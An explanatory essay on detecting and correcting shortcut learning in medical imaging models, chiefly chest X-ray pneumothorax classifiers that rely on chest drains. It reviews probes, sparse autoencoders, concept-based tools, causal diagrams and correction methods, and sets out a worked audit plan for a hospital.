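*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, shows how easily researchers can confuse information a model contains with information it uses. The study examined a network that cuts each image into 196 square patches and has 144 attention heads, which control how much information flows from each patch. On an X-ray with the text "D CLINO" in the corner, 34.6% of one head's attention went to a single patch of that text, compared with 0.5% if attention had been split evenly.

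The same head attended more to the top left corner than to the lungs in 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others. The head therefore responds to the text.

They then switched off the corresponding head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three heads changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7% of the images, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components carry the information about the text, so removing a few makes no difference. They describe the shortcut as invisible to tests of the model's output.

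But a network that ignored the text when making a diagnosis would give the same result. The network in which they found the head had learned from everyday photographs, so the head can't have developed to link hospital text with COVID-19. Painting over the text would have removed it for every component of the network. The researchers did paint over it, but reported only how the head's attention changed, not whether the diagnosis did.

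### Seventeen probes in MedCLIP

Probes can also show at what depth information appears in a network. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) proposed in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that this depth could reveal the type of shortcut. They planted shortcuts in medical images and attached probes along the networks to predict the disease at each depth. They measured confidence as the distance between a probe's predicted probability and 0.5, so 0.9 and 0.1 both give a confidence of 0.4. Noise spread over the whole image affected confidence in early layers, while small squares affected it in later ones. This makes sense, because a few neighbouring pixels are enough to detect noise, but recognising an object requires a wider view.

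Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They froze its image network and trained 17 probes, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end. The final probe did only slightly better on images with drains. The probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose, to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and to less than 0.25 for the others. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those labelled as having a drain.

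Pedersen and colleagues interpret the late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut such as a drain. However, the largest late difference is between patients with and without the disease. A collapsed lung is also a localised feature, so a network that recognised it properly could produce the same curve. Boland and colleagues could compare networks trained on biased and clean images, but there is no version of MedCLIP that never learned about drains. The confidence measure also doesn't distinguish between predictions of disease and health, so a higher confidence for a healthy patient with a drain could reflect either.

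The faulty drain labels described earlier are another weakness, especially for patients without a pneumothorax. The researchers also found a plain grey image in NIH-CXR14, the source of these X-rays, and, in the Spanish archive PadChest, a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

The evidence for early, diffuse shortcuts comes from PadChest, whose images came from two makes of scanner. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped at the third block, much as it had with planted noise. For an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), Pedersen and colleagues saw no pattern that looked like a shortcut. The published counts of training images suggest a reason:

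| Label in PadChest | Rate on Imaging Dynamics scanners | Rate on Philips scanners | AUROC from the scanner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.08% | 0.64% | 0.69 |
| Cardiomegaly | 8.7% | 9.3% | 0.51 |

The scanner helps predict pneumothorax but is almost useless for predicting cardiomegaly, so someone who had counted the cases could have forecast that only the pneumothorax probes would use it. It is encouraging that this forecast matches the result, but the test set included only four patients with a pneumothorax who had been scanned on an Imaging Dynamics machine. Those machines' images also carry an "R" marker, so the probes could have detected that letter instead of noise.

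### From activations to a list of features

A probe requires someone to choose a property first, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts without one. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few parts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the idea behind it. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A large collection of images may involve thousands of concepts, but any one image contains only a few of them. In simplified form, a common version computes:

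z = the k largest values of (W·x + b), with the rest set to zero

x̂ = V·z + c

The activations x might be 768 numbers, and z might have 12,288 entries, of which at most 64 can be nonzero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the rebuilt activations x̂ as close as possible to x. Each entry of z is a feature. To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the images that give it the highest values and describes what they share.

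Sparse autoencoders are not especially good at detecting a concept that someone has already named. Peng and colleagues cite an evaluation on 113 text tasks in which classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. This is unsurprising, since features computed from the activations can't contain more information than the activations do. Peng and colleagues argue that the method's strength is listing concepts that nobody had to specify, and they suggest using it to look for false correlations.

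In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested whether such lists make sense for medical images. They trained autoencoders on the activations of two image models for 909,873 CT and MRI slices. A vision-language model then described 100 of the clearest features from each image model, using example images and their records. In a separate run, the same vision-language model had to pick the right description of each feature out of five. It picked correctly for 83 features from one image model and 70 from the other, compared with 20 expected by chance for each.

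Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the activations of a network with random weights. Some reconstructed the activations well, even though the activations were of little use for recognising anatomy. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's features mean anything.

The named features described the type of scan, the plane of the image, the anatomy and the patient's demographics. Several of these would appear in a causal diagram as possible shortcuts. But the dataset excluded diseased patients, and the study did not train a diagnostic model, so there was no shortcut to find. A language model that had seen the records wrote the descriptions, and no clinician checked them.

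### Goodfire's chest X-ray experiment

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the most complete attempt to go from a list of features to a corrected diagnostic model. They started with the drain-dependent classifier mentioned earlier, a linear classifier trained on the output of RAD-DINO, an existing chest X-ray network that they left unchanged. Half of the classifier's 1,152 training X-rays showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither.

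They then searched for shortcuts in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without a pneumothorax in the training set.
3. For each of these, they showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays on which the feature was strongest, with the relevant areas highlighted, and asked for a score from 0 (real evidence of a pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly spurious).

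Claude gave 38 features a score of at least 8. One marked a chest drain crossing the lung, and another marked the leads and snaps of ECG electrodes. Others marked the black strip at the bottom edge of the image and text at the top with the words "portable" or "upright". Someone who knew the clinic could have expected that text to matter, because portable X-rays are usually of sicker patients.

To correct the classifier, the researchers used the 38 features to rank 600 X-rays, separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax. They compared the top 40% of each group with its bottom 40% to find directions in RAD-DINO's activations along which the suspicious features vary. They then retrained the classifier, penalizing it when its score changed along those directions.

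Several versions of the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 33%, the level with ordinary training, to at least 56%, the level with balanced training. This is better evidence than a probe could provide that the classifier used the penalised directions, because penalising directions it ignored would not have helped. The directions also covered almost all of the drain direction that the researchers had separately calculated using drain labels.

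It is less clear that the correction can do better than balanced training. Each group had only 25 test patients, so an accuracy of 56% (14 out of 25) is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 37% to 73%. The researchers also tried several penalties and different numbers of directions, which made a high score by chance more likely. Even 56% is only slightly better than guessing, so the corrected classifier still did poorly at detecting untreated pneumothorax or healthy lungs with a drain.

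### How much did the designers already know?

Fel and colleagues chose drains, a shortcut that radiologists had documented years earlier, and built a dataset in which drains predicted the label perfectly. That made the dataset a good test of whether the method can recover a known shortcut, but it also made drains almost certain to be among the 120 features. In an ordinary archive, a shortcut that affects a few patients might not rank in the top 1% of features.

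The correction also used drain labels, although Claude never saw them. The 600 X-rays used to calculate the directions included 150 from each combination of pneumothorax and drain. A hospital that didn't suspect drains could not have assembled that set, or chosen the strength of the penalty as Fel and colleagues did, by checking worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients grouped by the same labels.

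The instructions to Claude contained more general knowledge. In one version, the researchers told Claude that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and Claude picked out 24 features as tubes or drains. In the version that produced the 38 features, they didn't mention drains but asked Claude to look for cues related to "how, where or on whom the images were acquired" or to what else was happening to the patient. They listed medical devices, image borders, burned-in text, patient positioning and findings that tend to occur together with the disease.

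The prompt covers much of what an epidemiologist would ask about a dataset. Claude's training data probably also included discussions of chest drains, a standard example in the literature on shortcuts. The autoencoder turned these broad categories into particular features that separated the training images. No one had to look through the images, which would save an auditor a lot of work.

The prompt also determines what the tool is likely to miss, because Claude had to score ordinary anatomy near the middle of the scale unless a feature clearly tracked something extraneous. The tool might therefore miss a classifier's reliance on body shape as a sign of the patient's sex, since features for breast tissue or chest size would probably score about 5. It might also miss a scanner's noise signature, which Claude would have to recognise from five highlighted images. The experiment also corrected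 all the selected features together, so it doesn't show whether the classifier had used the electrode leads, the text or the borders.

### Tools that need an expert or a list

Pahde and colleagues, whose software picks out unusual behaviour for an expert to check, found a clear advantage in examining the network's internal units. When they grouped skin photographs by their heat maps, those with the dark circle left by a microscope formed a cluster because the circle is always in the same place. Photographs with rulers were scattered, since a ruler can lie anywhere, but they formed a cluster when the researchers grouped images by which internal units had contributed to the answer.

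This search can fail when a shortcut is too common. If most images of a class contain a timestamp, using it is normal for the network and doesn't stand out. Pahde and colleagues found that their planted timestamp was not always a clear outlier. For such cases they recommend a different method, which sorts a network's predictions into a few typical strategies. Rulers and plasters, the best-known artefacts in their skin data, had already appeared in earlier papers.

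*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 existing detection methods in one program. The program works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces to summarise each image. The user supplies the diagnosis and a recorded attribute such as sex, age or race, and the program checks whether the embeddings contain information about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis explains.

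On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 methods compared flagged sex as a possible shortcut, depending on the image model. Three of the 13 flag a shortcut even in artificial data that has none. Without those three, three to five of the remaining ten flagged sex. Finding sex in an embedding doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on it. The program also can't test an attribute that nobody recorded.

### Shortcuts that were on nobody's list

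Two tools have found shortcuts that their users had not named beforehand, both in everyday photographs. The first, SemanticLens, compares each unit in a network with a list of concepts written by the user. It passes the images that activate the unit most strongly through a second model, which represents pictures and words in the same space. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) applied the tool to a network's "ox" class, then examined by hand the important units that matched nothing on the list.

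Those units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three were common in the training photographs of oxen, many of which show farmers at work. The researchers then generated pictures containing these features but no ox. The network had more trouble telling the pictures from real photographs of oxen when they showed a person pulling a cart under palm trees. The unmatched units were useful because the user had already accounted for the units for expected features, such as horns and fur. SemanticLens would be less helpful if a shortcut shared a unit with a legitimate feature, because the unit could match the list and nobody would inspect it.

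The second tool, BEE, reads a classifier's weights (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*). It starts with a model that represents images and words in the same space. The initial weights for a class such as "fire truck" are the model's representation of those words. Training the classifier on labelled photographs then moves the weights towards whatever helps to predict the label. BEE collects possible concepts from captions of the training images, removes those that belong to the classes, and ranks the rest by how closely they match the final weights.

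For a linear classifier, this comes close to directly measuring how much the classifier uses a concept. The score for an image with representation x is w·x, so adding a concept's vector c to x changes the score by w·c. If the model represents a concept but the classifier doesn't use it, the change is zero.

BEE identified "firemen" as a shortcut for the fire truck class. Păduraru and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it answered "fire truck" 93.4% of the time. They report that most of the shortcuts they found in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, were previously unexplored. BEE doesn't need photographs that break the pattern, such as firemen without a truck, so it can work even when the test data contain the same bias as the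 training data.

BEE does need the shortcut to be described in words. A caption might mention a fireman, but it is unlikely to mention the noise of a particular scanner or a slight difference in contrast. The medical test of BEE used the text of chest examination notes, where every candidate shortcut is already a word or phrase. Applying BEE to X-rays would require captions that describe devices, borders and positioning as well as disease, and someone would have to decide that those details were worth describing.

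## How can causal diagrams and interpretability tools be combined in an audit?

An audit can use a causal diagram to name suspects, then use interpretability tools and other tests to check which of them a trained model relies on and what the diagram missed. It has seven steps:

1. State the deployment setting.
2. Draw how the patients, images and labels came to be in the training data.
3. List each open path to the label that will change in the deployment setting.
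4. Name the trace that each path would leave in the image.
5. Choose a test for each trace.
6. Use open-ended tools to look for shortcuts that are not on the list.
7. For each shortcut, decide whether to remove it, rebalance the data, restrict the model's use or accept it.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but the sequence as a whole is untested.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in emergency patients before anyone has treated them. It plans to train the model on 10,000 chest X-rays, 500 of which show a pneumothorax, from its own archive and a neighbouring hospital's. Of the patients with a pneumothorax, 75% have a chest drain, compared with 1% of the others.

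### Stating the use and drawing the diagram

"Detecting pneumothorax" is too vague to show which paths will change. The hospital has to specify which patients the model is for, at what point in their care it will be used, and who will read the score. Here the patients are adults with chest pain or breathlessness who don't yet have a drain. The image is their first X-ray in the emergency department, and a doctor will see the score next to it. If the hospital also wanted to use the model to check whether treated lungs had re-expanded, it would need to test the model separately for that use, because most of those patients have drains.

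Castro and colleagues recommend first gathering a dataset's background, including how patients entered it, which machines took the images, and who assigned the labels and by what rules. They then recommend asking whether the image causes the label, how the deployment patients and scanners will differ, and whether selection depended on the image, the disease or both. The last step is to draw the causal diagram, and they provide a general one of the imaging workflow that others can adapt.

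In this example, asking about the labels reveals an easily overlooked path from the drain to the label. Software extracted the labels from written reports. A radiologist who sees a drain may mention the pneumothorax it was meant to treat, even if the lung has since re-expanded. The software then labels a normal lung as collapsed, and training rewards the model for predicting the same wrong label.

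| Path in the archive | In emergency patients before treatment | Trace in the image | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain | Absent | Tube | Compare patients with and without drains |
| Reports still mention a pneumothorax after the lung has re-expanded | Absent | Tube beside a normal lung | Ask a radiologist to relabel a sample |
| Inserting a catheter near the lung punctures it | Rare | Catheter | Test patients with a catheter and no pneumothorax |
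| Staff X-ray very ill patients at the bedside | Different mix of patients | "Portable" text, posture, type of machine | Compare bedside X-rays only with each other |
| The two hospitals differ in their patients and reports | Only one hospital will use the model | Scanner signature, side markers | Score each hospital separately |
| Age and sex affect the risk | Mostly unchanged | Bones, body shape | Vary how strongly the model encodes them |

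*RoentMod*, a paper about a program that edits chest X-rays, lists three well-established sources of shortcuts: differences between institutions or care settings, patients' demographics, and medical devices. All three appear in the table. The path through outdated reports fits none of them, so someone working only from that list could miss it.

The auditor can rank the suspects before running any expensive tests. For a feature that is either present or absent, the AUROC it would achieve alone is:

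AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of patients with the disease who have the feature − share of other patients who have it)

Drains would score ½ + ½ × (0.75 − 0.01) = 0.87. If staff took 60% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax at the bedside and 50% of the others, the bedside machine would score 0.55, so the auditor should check drains first. The ranking is rough because several weak features can together predict the diagnosis well. The auditor should also train a small network to predict each feature from the image, since the model can't use a feature that leaves no detectable trace there.

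### Where the disease and the shortcut disagree

The most direct test is to check the model on patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For drains, these are patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, and patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. The auditor should measure sensitivity, the share of pneumothoraces that the model detects, among patients without a drain, at the threshold the hospital will use. The AUROC for these patients would not reveal whether all their scores are too low, because it depends only on how the scores rank.

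The archive contains only 125 untreated pneumothoraces and 95 patients with a drain for some other reason. If the hospital sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, the test set will contain 25 of the first group and 19 of the second. A model that finds 15 of the 25 untreated cases has a sensitivity of 60%, but the true figure could be from about 41% to 77%. Measuring it to within five percentage points would take about 370 untreated cases, or a random test set of nearly 30,000 X-rays. It would be much less work to search the records for untreated cases and add them to the test set.

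Matching helps with shortcuts that come from differences between patients. The auditor could compare each patient who has an untreated pneumothorax with another patient of the same age and sex at the same hospital, much as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures. Matching on urgency or use of the bedside machine is riskier because both are partly effects of the disease, and matching on a common effect can create a false association. It makes sense to report the results with and without matching on them.

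An outside test set is useful only if it breaks the suspected path. The neighbouring hospital has different scanners, but its drains look the same. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing alone may not expose a bad model, because a shortcut can work in both places. To test whether a model relies on drains, patients' first emergency X-rays from the same hospital would be better than an archive from another country.

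The auditor can also edit the drain out of an image and see whether the score drops. This holds the patient constant, but the editing may leave marks that affect the score. Erasing an irrelevant strip of the same size elsewhere would show how much of the drop the editing causes.

### Beer, beans and covered lungs

Erasing the harmless strip is a negative control, a test on an outcome or input that should show no effect, so that any effect reveals bias. Researchers at Dartmouth Health used unlikely outcomes for this purpose. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they trained models to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, using over 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study.

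NDNR's *AI Shortcuts Create False Findings in Medical Imaging* gives scores of 63% for predicting whether patients avoided beans and 73% for beer. It calls these scores accuracies, which are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each. The researchers ruled out both chance and the possibility that the knee really shows whether someone avoids beer.

Dartmouth Health's release *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that the models relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. If people at one site drink more beer than people at another, recognising the site helps predict who drinks it.

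Adjusting for these signals helped little. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that when you prevent a model from learning one signal, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored". The models could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Beer is an imperfect negative control because age, sex and body weight affect people's knees and may also affect what they drink. Some of the 73% could therefore come from the patients' bodies instead of the equipment. The best control outcome shares only the suspected path with the disease. The auditor of the pneumothorax model could test for traces of urgency by training the same kind of network to predict whether staff took the X-ray at night, when a larger share of scans is urgent. Success would show that the images contain such a trace, but not that the pneumothorax model uses it, because the control network is a different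 model trained on a different label.

An auditor can test the pneumothorax model itself with a negative control on the input, by covering the lungs and checking whether the model can still predict the disease. Tsue and colleagues did a similar test by removing the breast from mammograms. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts from covering parts of chest X-rays. In eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, the performance scores showed no sign of shortcuts, but a model can still use the wrong feature within the right part of an image.

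A drain lies over the lung, so covering the lungs hides it too, and a model that depends entirely on drains would pass the test. The test is better suited to text, borders and side markers. The cover should be a plain rectangle, because one that followed the edge of the lungs would reveal their shape.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Age is harder to classify as a shortcut than a chest drain, because age affects the risk of a collapsed lung. A model may be right to use age, but if it relies on age too heavily, it will miss collapsed lungs in patients whose age is unusual for the condition. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) devised a test for such cases in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*.

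Brown and colleagues gave a diagnostic network a second output, which predicts the patient's age. Training that output normally makes the shared part of the network represent age more clearly, while reversing its updates removes information about age. They trained 125 versions of the network, with five random starts for each of 25 settings. They then measured how well a simple predictor could recover age from each version, and how much the version's error rates varied with the patient's age. If versions that encode age more strongly are also less fair, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

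They tested this on models that detect fluid around the lung. In the original data, patients with fluid were on average about three years older than the others, and the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.22. When they removed images to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. After they balanced the ages, there was no significant correlation.

How well a model encoded age was a poor indicator of whether it used age unfairly. Age could be recovered with an average error of about nine years from some models trained on balanced data and some trained on the widened gap, so a linear probe would have given similar results for both groups. But performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the widened gap.

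The test can also count against a suspected shortcut. Patients with acne were almost 19 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, and a skin model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older people. Yet changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. Other possible explanations are that acne looks different in older patients or that there were too few examples of it. The result is not clear-cut, however, because the correlation for acne was 0.18, not far below the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

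Methods like this one offer some guidance on how to reduce a shortcut, because they produce many alternative models, though *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) objects that they offer little. When Brown and colleagues tested whether race was a shortcut for detecting an enlarged heart, several of the alternative models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

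To run this test on the pneumothorax model, the hospital would need every patient's age, enough cases at each age to measure error rates, and the computing time to train many networks. The test is worth the effort for age and sex but would add little for drains, because a model used before treatment shouldn't rely on a drain at all, and the disagreement groups show any such reliance directly.

### Finding suspects that nobody listed

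After dealing with the suspected shortcuts already listed, the auditor can look for others by reviewing the model's errors, clustering its heat maps or naming its internal features, but no single method is enough. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* points out that averaging heat maps over a whole dataset, as Achara and colleagues do, assumes that a shortcut has a similar position in every image. Drains vary in position, so the auditor should also examine individual images and groups of errors.

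The auditor then checks each newly suspected shortcut against the diagram. If the search turns up ECG electrodes, the auditor asks who gets them and whether that will differ in the emergency department. If no path explains the feature, as with the missing view markers on mammograms, the diagram is incomplete and the auditor should ask the staff who took the images.

Language models can also suggest possible shortcuts. In the Goodfire experiment, Fel and colleagues had Claude score a network's internal features without access to drain labels. *LADDER* (2024) uses language models to suggest what a classifier's errors have in common. On pneumothorax images from the NIH archive, every language model tested named the chest tube. In both cases, though, the models may have already learned this standard example in training.

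The most complete method comes from text classification. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns that might predict the answer. The model wrote each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. In a task that involved deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "never" was associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86.

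The method then tests each suggested pattern in two stages. It first checks whether the pattern predicts a label in two separate parts of the data. If so, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the method measures whether the classifier's answer shifts. Of ten patterns tested this way, the older language model BERT used nine and its successor RoBERTa used six. In a sentiment task, the classifiers used none of the patterns the method found.

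A causal diagram of how people wrote those sentences would have been the same for BERT and RoBERTa, so only the edits could show how the models differed. The patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed were mostly well known, such as negation and shared words. Applying the method to X-rays would also require a detector for each suspected shortcut, since no short program can detect a drain in an image.

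A coding agent can build such a detector. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians told an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 what model they wanted, and the agent wrote and tested the code. For the pneumothorax task, the clinician named the chest drain as a likely shortcut. The NIH archive had no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on a small public dataset, and the clinician approved.

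The study therefore shows that an agent can act on a suspected shortcut, but not that it can identify one itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents could analyse shortcut reliance before building a model, but they did not test this. None of these studies asked a language model to list suspected shortcuts from only a description of how a dataset was produced, and then counted how many of them a trained model used. Such a test would be easy to run and would also show whether language models produce better lists than clinicians do.

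### Removing, rebalancing, restricting or accepting

Once an auditor has identified a shortcut, they can correct it in several ways. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared them on CheXpert X-rays. They chose training images so that a patient's sex correctly predicted whether there was fluid around the lung 95% of the time. They then tested the models on images with this relationship reversed.

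Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often. Adversarial training penalises the network if a second classifier can recover the patient's sex from its features. Disentanglement divides the features into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them, measured for example by distance correlation or mutual information.

| Correction | AUROC with the relationship reversed | Training time (minutes) |
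|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 6 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 14 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 19 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 2 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.85 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52 |

The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so on these X-rays the simplest method did as well as any. The combination had a clearer advantage on eye scans with a planted noise pattern, scoring 0.98 compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone. All of these methods need a label for the shortcut, and the study dealt with only one known shortcut at a time.

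Rebalancing would be harder in the hospital's archive, which has 9,405 X-rays with neither a drain nor a pneumothorax but only 95 with a drain alone. Balancing the two groups would mean training on each of those 95 images 99 times as often as on each image in the larger group, and the network might memorise them. The hospital could instead leave out every patient with a drain, since the model will never be used on them. That would remove the path completely, but it would also remove three-quarters of the pneumothorax cases.

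A correction that takes less work changes the network's scores without changing the network. Kina and Petersen recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. In their hardest comparison, between untreated pneumothoraces and healthy lungs with drains, a standard network's AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. In the easy comparison, between pneumothoraces with drains and healthy lungs without them, it fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The test sets had only 100 images each.

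The correction can also overshoot. With MedImageInsight, a large pretrained model, it raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.89 in the hard comparison but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.73 in the easy one. This suggests that the presence of a drain now lowered the model's score for the disease.

Recalibration requires knowing whether each patient has a drain, which is simple in the emergency department because no patient there has one. With this archive's drain rates, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 99/25, or about 4, which raises a score from 20% to about 50%.

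Recalibration can correct a threshold that misses too many patients, but the AUROC among untreated patients would stay the same because their order doesn't change. If the network never learned to recognise a faint lung edge, recalibration won't fix that.

Retraining may remove the shortcut. After the clinician's request, the agent in the study by Zhao and colleagues balanced the training groups, used adversarial training and added two general techniques against overfitting. Among patients without drains, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on SIIM-ACR, from 0.87 to 0.96 on another public dataset, VinDr-CXR, and from 0.70 to 0.90 at a hospital in Nagoya. The share of false alarms that involved a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. Because the agent made all these changes together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the shortcut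 and how much from better training in general.

The agent also wrote instructions on when to use the model, such as for emergency patients who do not yet have a drain. It warned that the model has not been validated for patients who already have one, for whom its sensitivity is only 55%. Among patients without drains, the model at its default threshold detects 68% of pneumothoraces and correctly clears 85% of those who have no pneumothorax. Out of 1,000 emergency patients, 50 of them with a pneumothorax, it would miss 16 and raise about 140 false alarms. The default threshold favours avoiding false alarms, although the agent noted in the instructions that missing a pneumothorax is more harmful, so a hospital could reasonably lower the threshold.

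Some features need no correction. If age has the same relationship to pneumothorax in the emergency department as in the archive, and error rates do not vary much with age, the hospital can let the model use age. The hospital should still rerun all the tests after correcting for any other feature, because the knee models switched to other signals when the researchers blocked one.

### What an audit costs

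Metadata is often missing, and filling the gaps by machine creates new errors. On its own test set, the drain detector in the study by Zhao and colleagues found every drain and labelled 97.1% of images correctly, so its mistakes were all false alarms. At that rate, it would wrongly report a drain in at least 270 of the hospital's 9,405 X-rays with neither a drain nor a pneumothorax. Only 95 patients without a pneumothorax really have a drain, so about three-quarters of the detector's "drain, no pneumothorax" group would have no drain. The model would do well on most of that group even if it relied heavily on drains. A radiologist could fix this by checking the roughly 370 flagged images.

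A wrong diagram is harder to notice, but the auditor can find some errors by checking it against the records. Suppose the hospital's diagram connects the choice of hospital to the use of drains only through pneumothorax. Drains should then be equally common at both hospitals among patients with a pneumothorax. If they are much more common at the neighbouring hospital, the diagram is missing an arrow, perhaps because surgeons there receive patients whose lungs have collapsed repeatedly. The auditor can add the arrow and look for traces of surgery.

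An auditor can't use records to find a path that depends on people missing from them, such as patients whose small collapses a doctor treated without ordering an X-ray. The auditor will learn about these patients only by asking the doctors.
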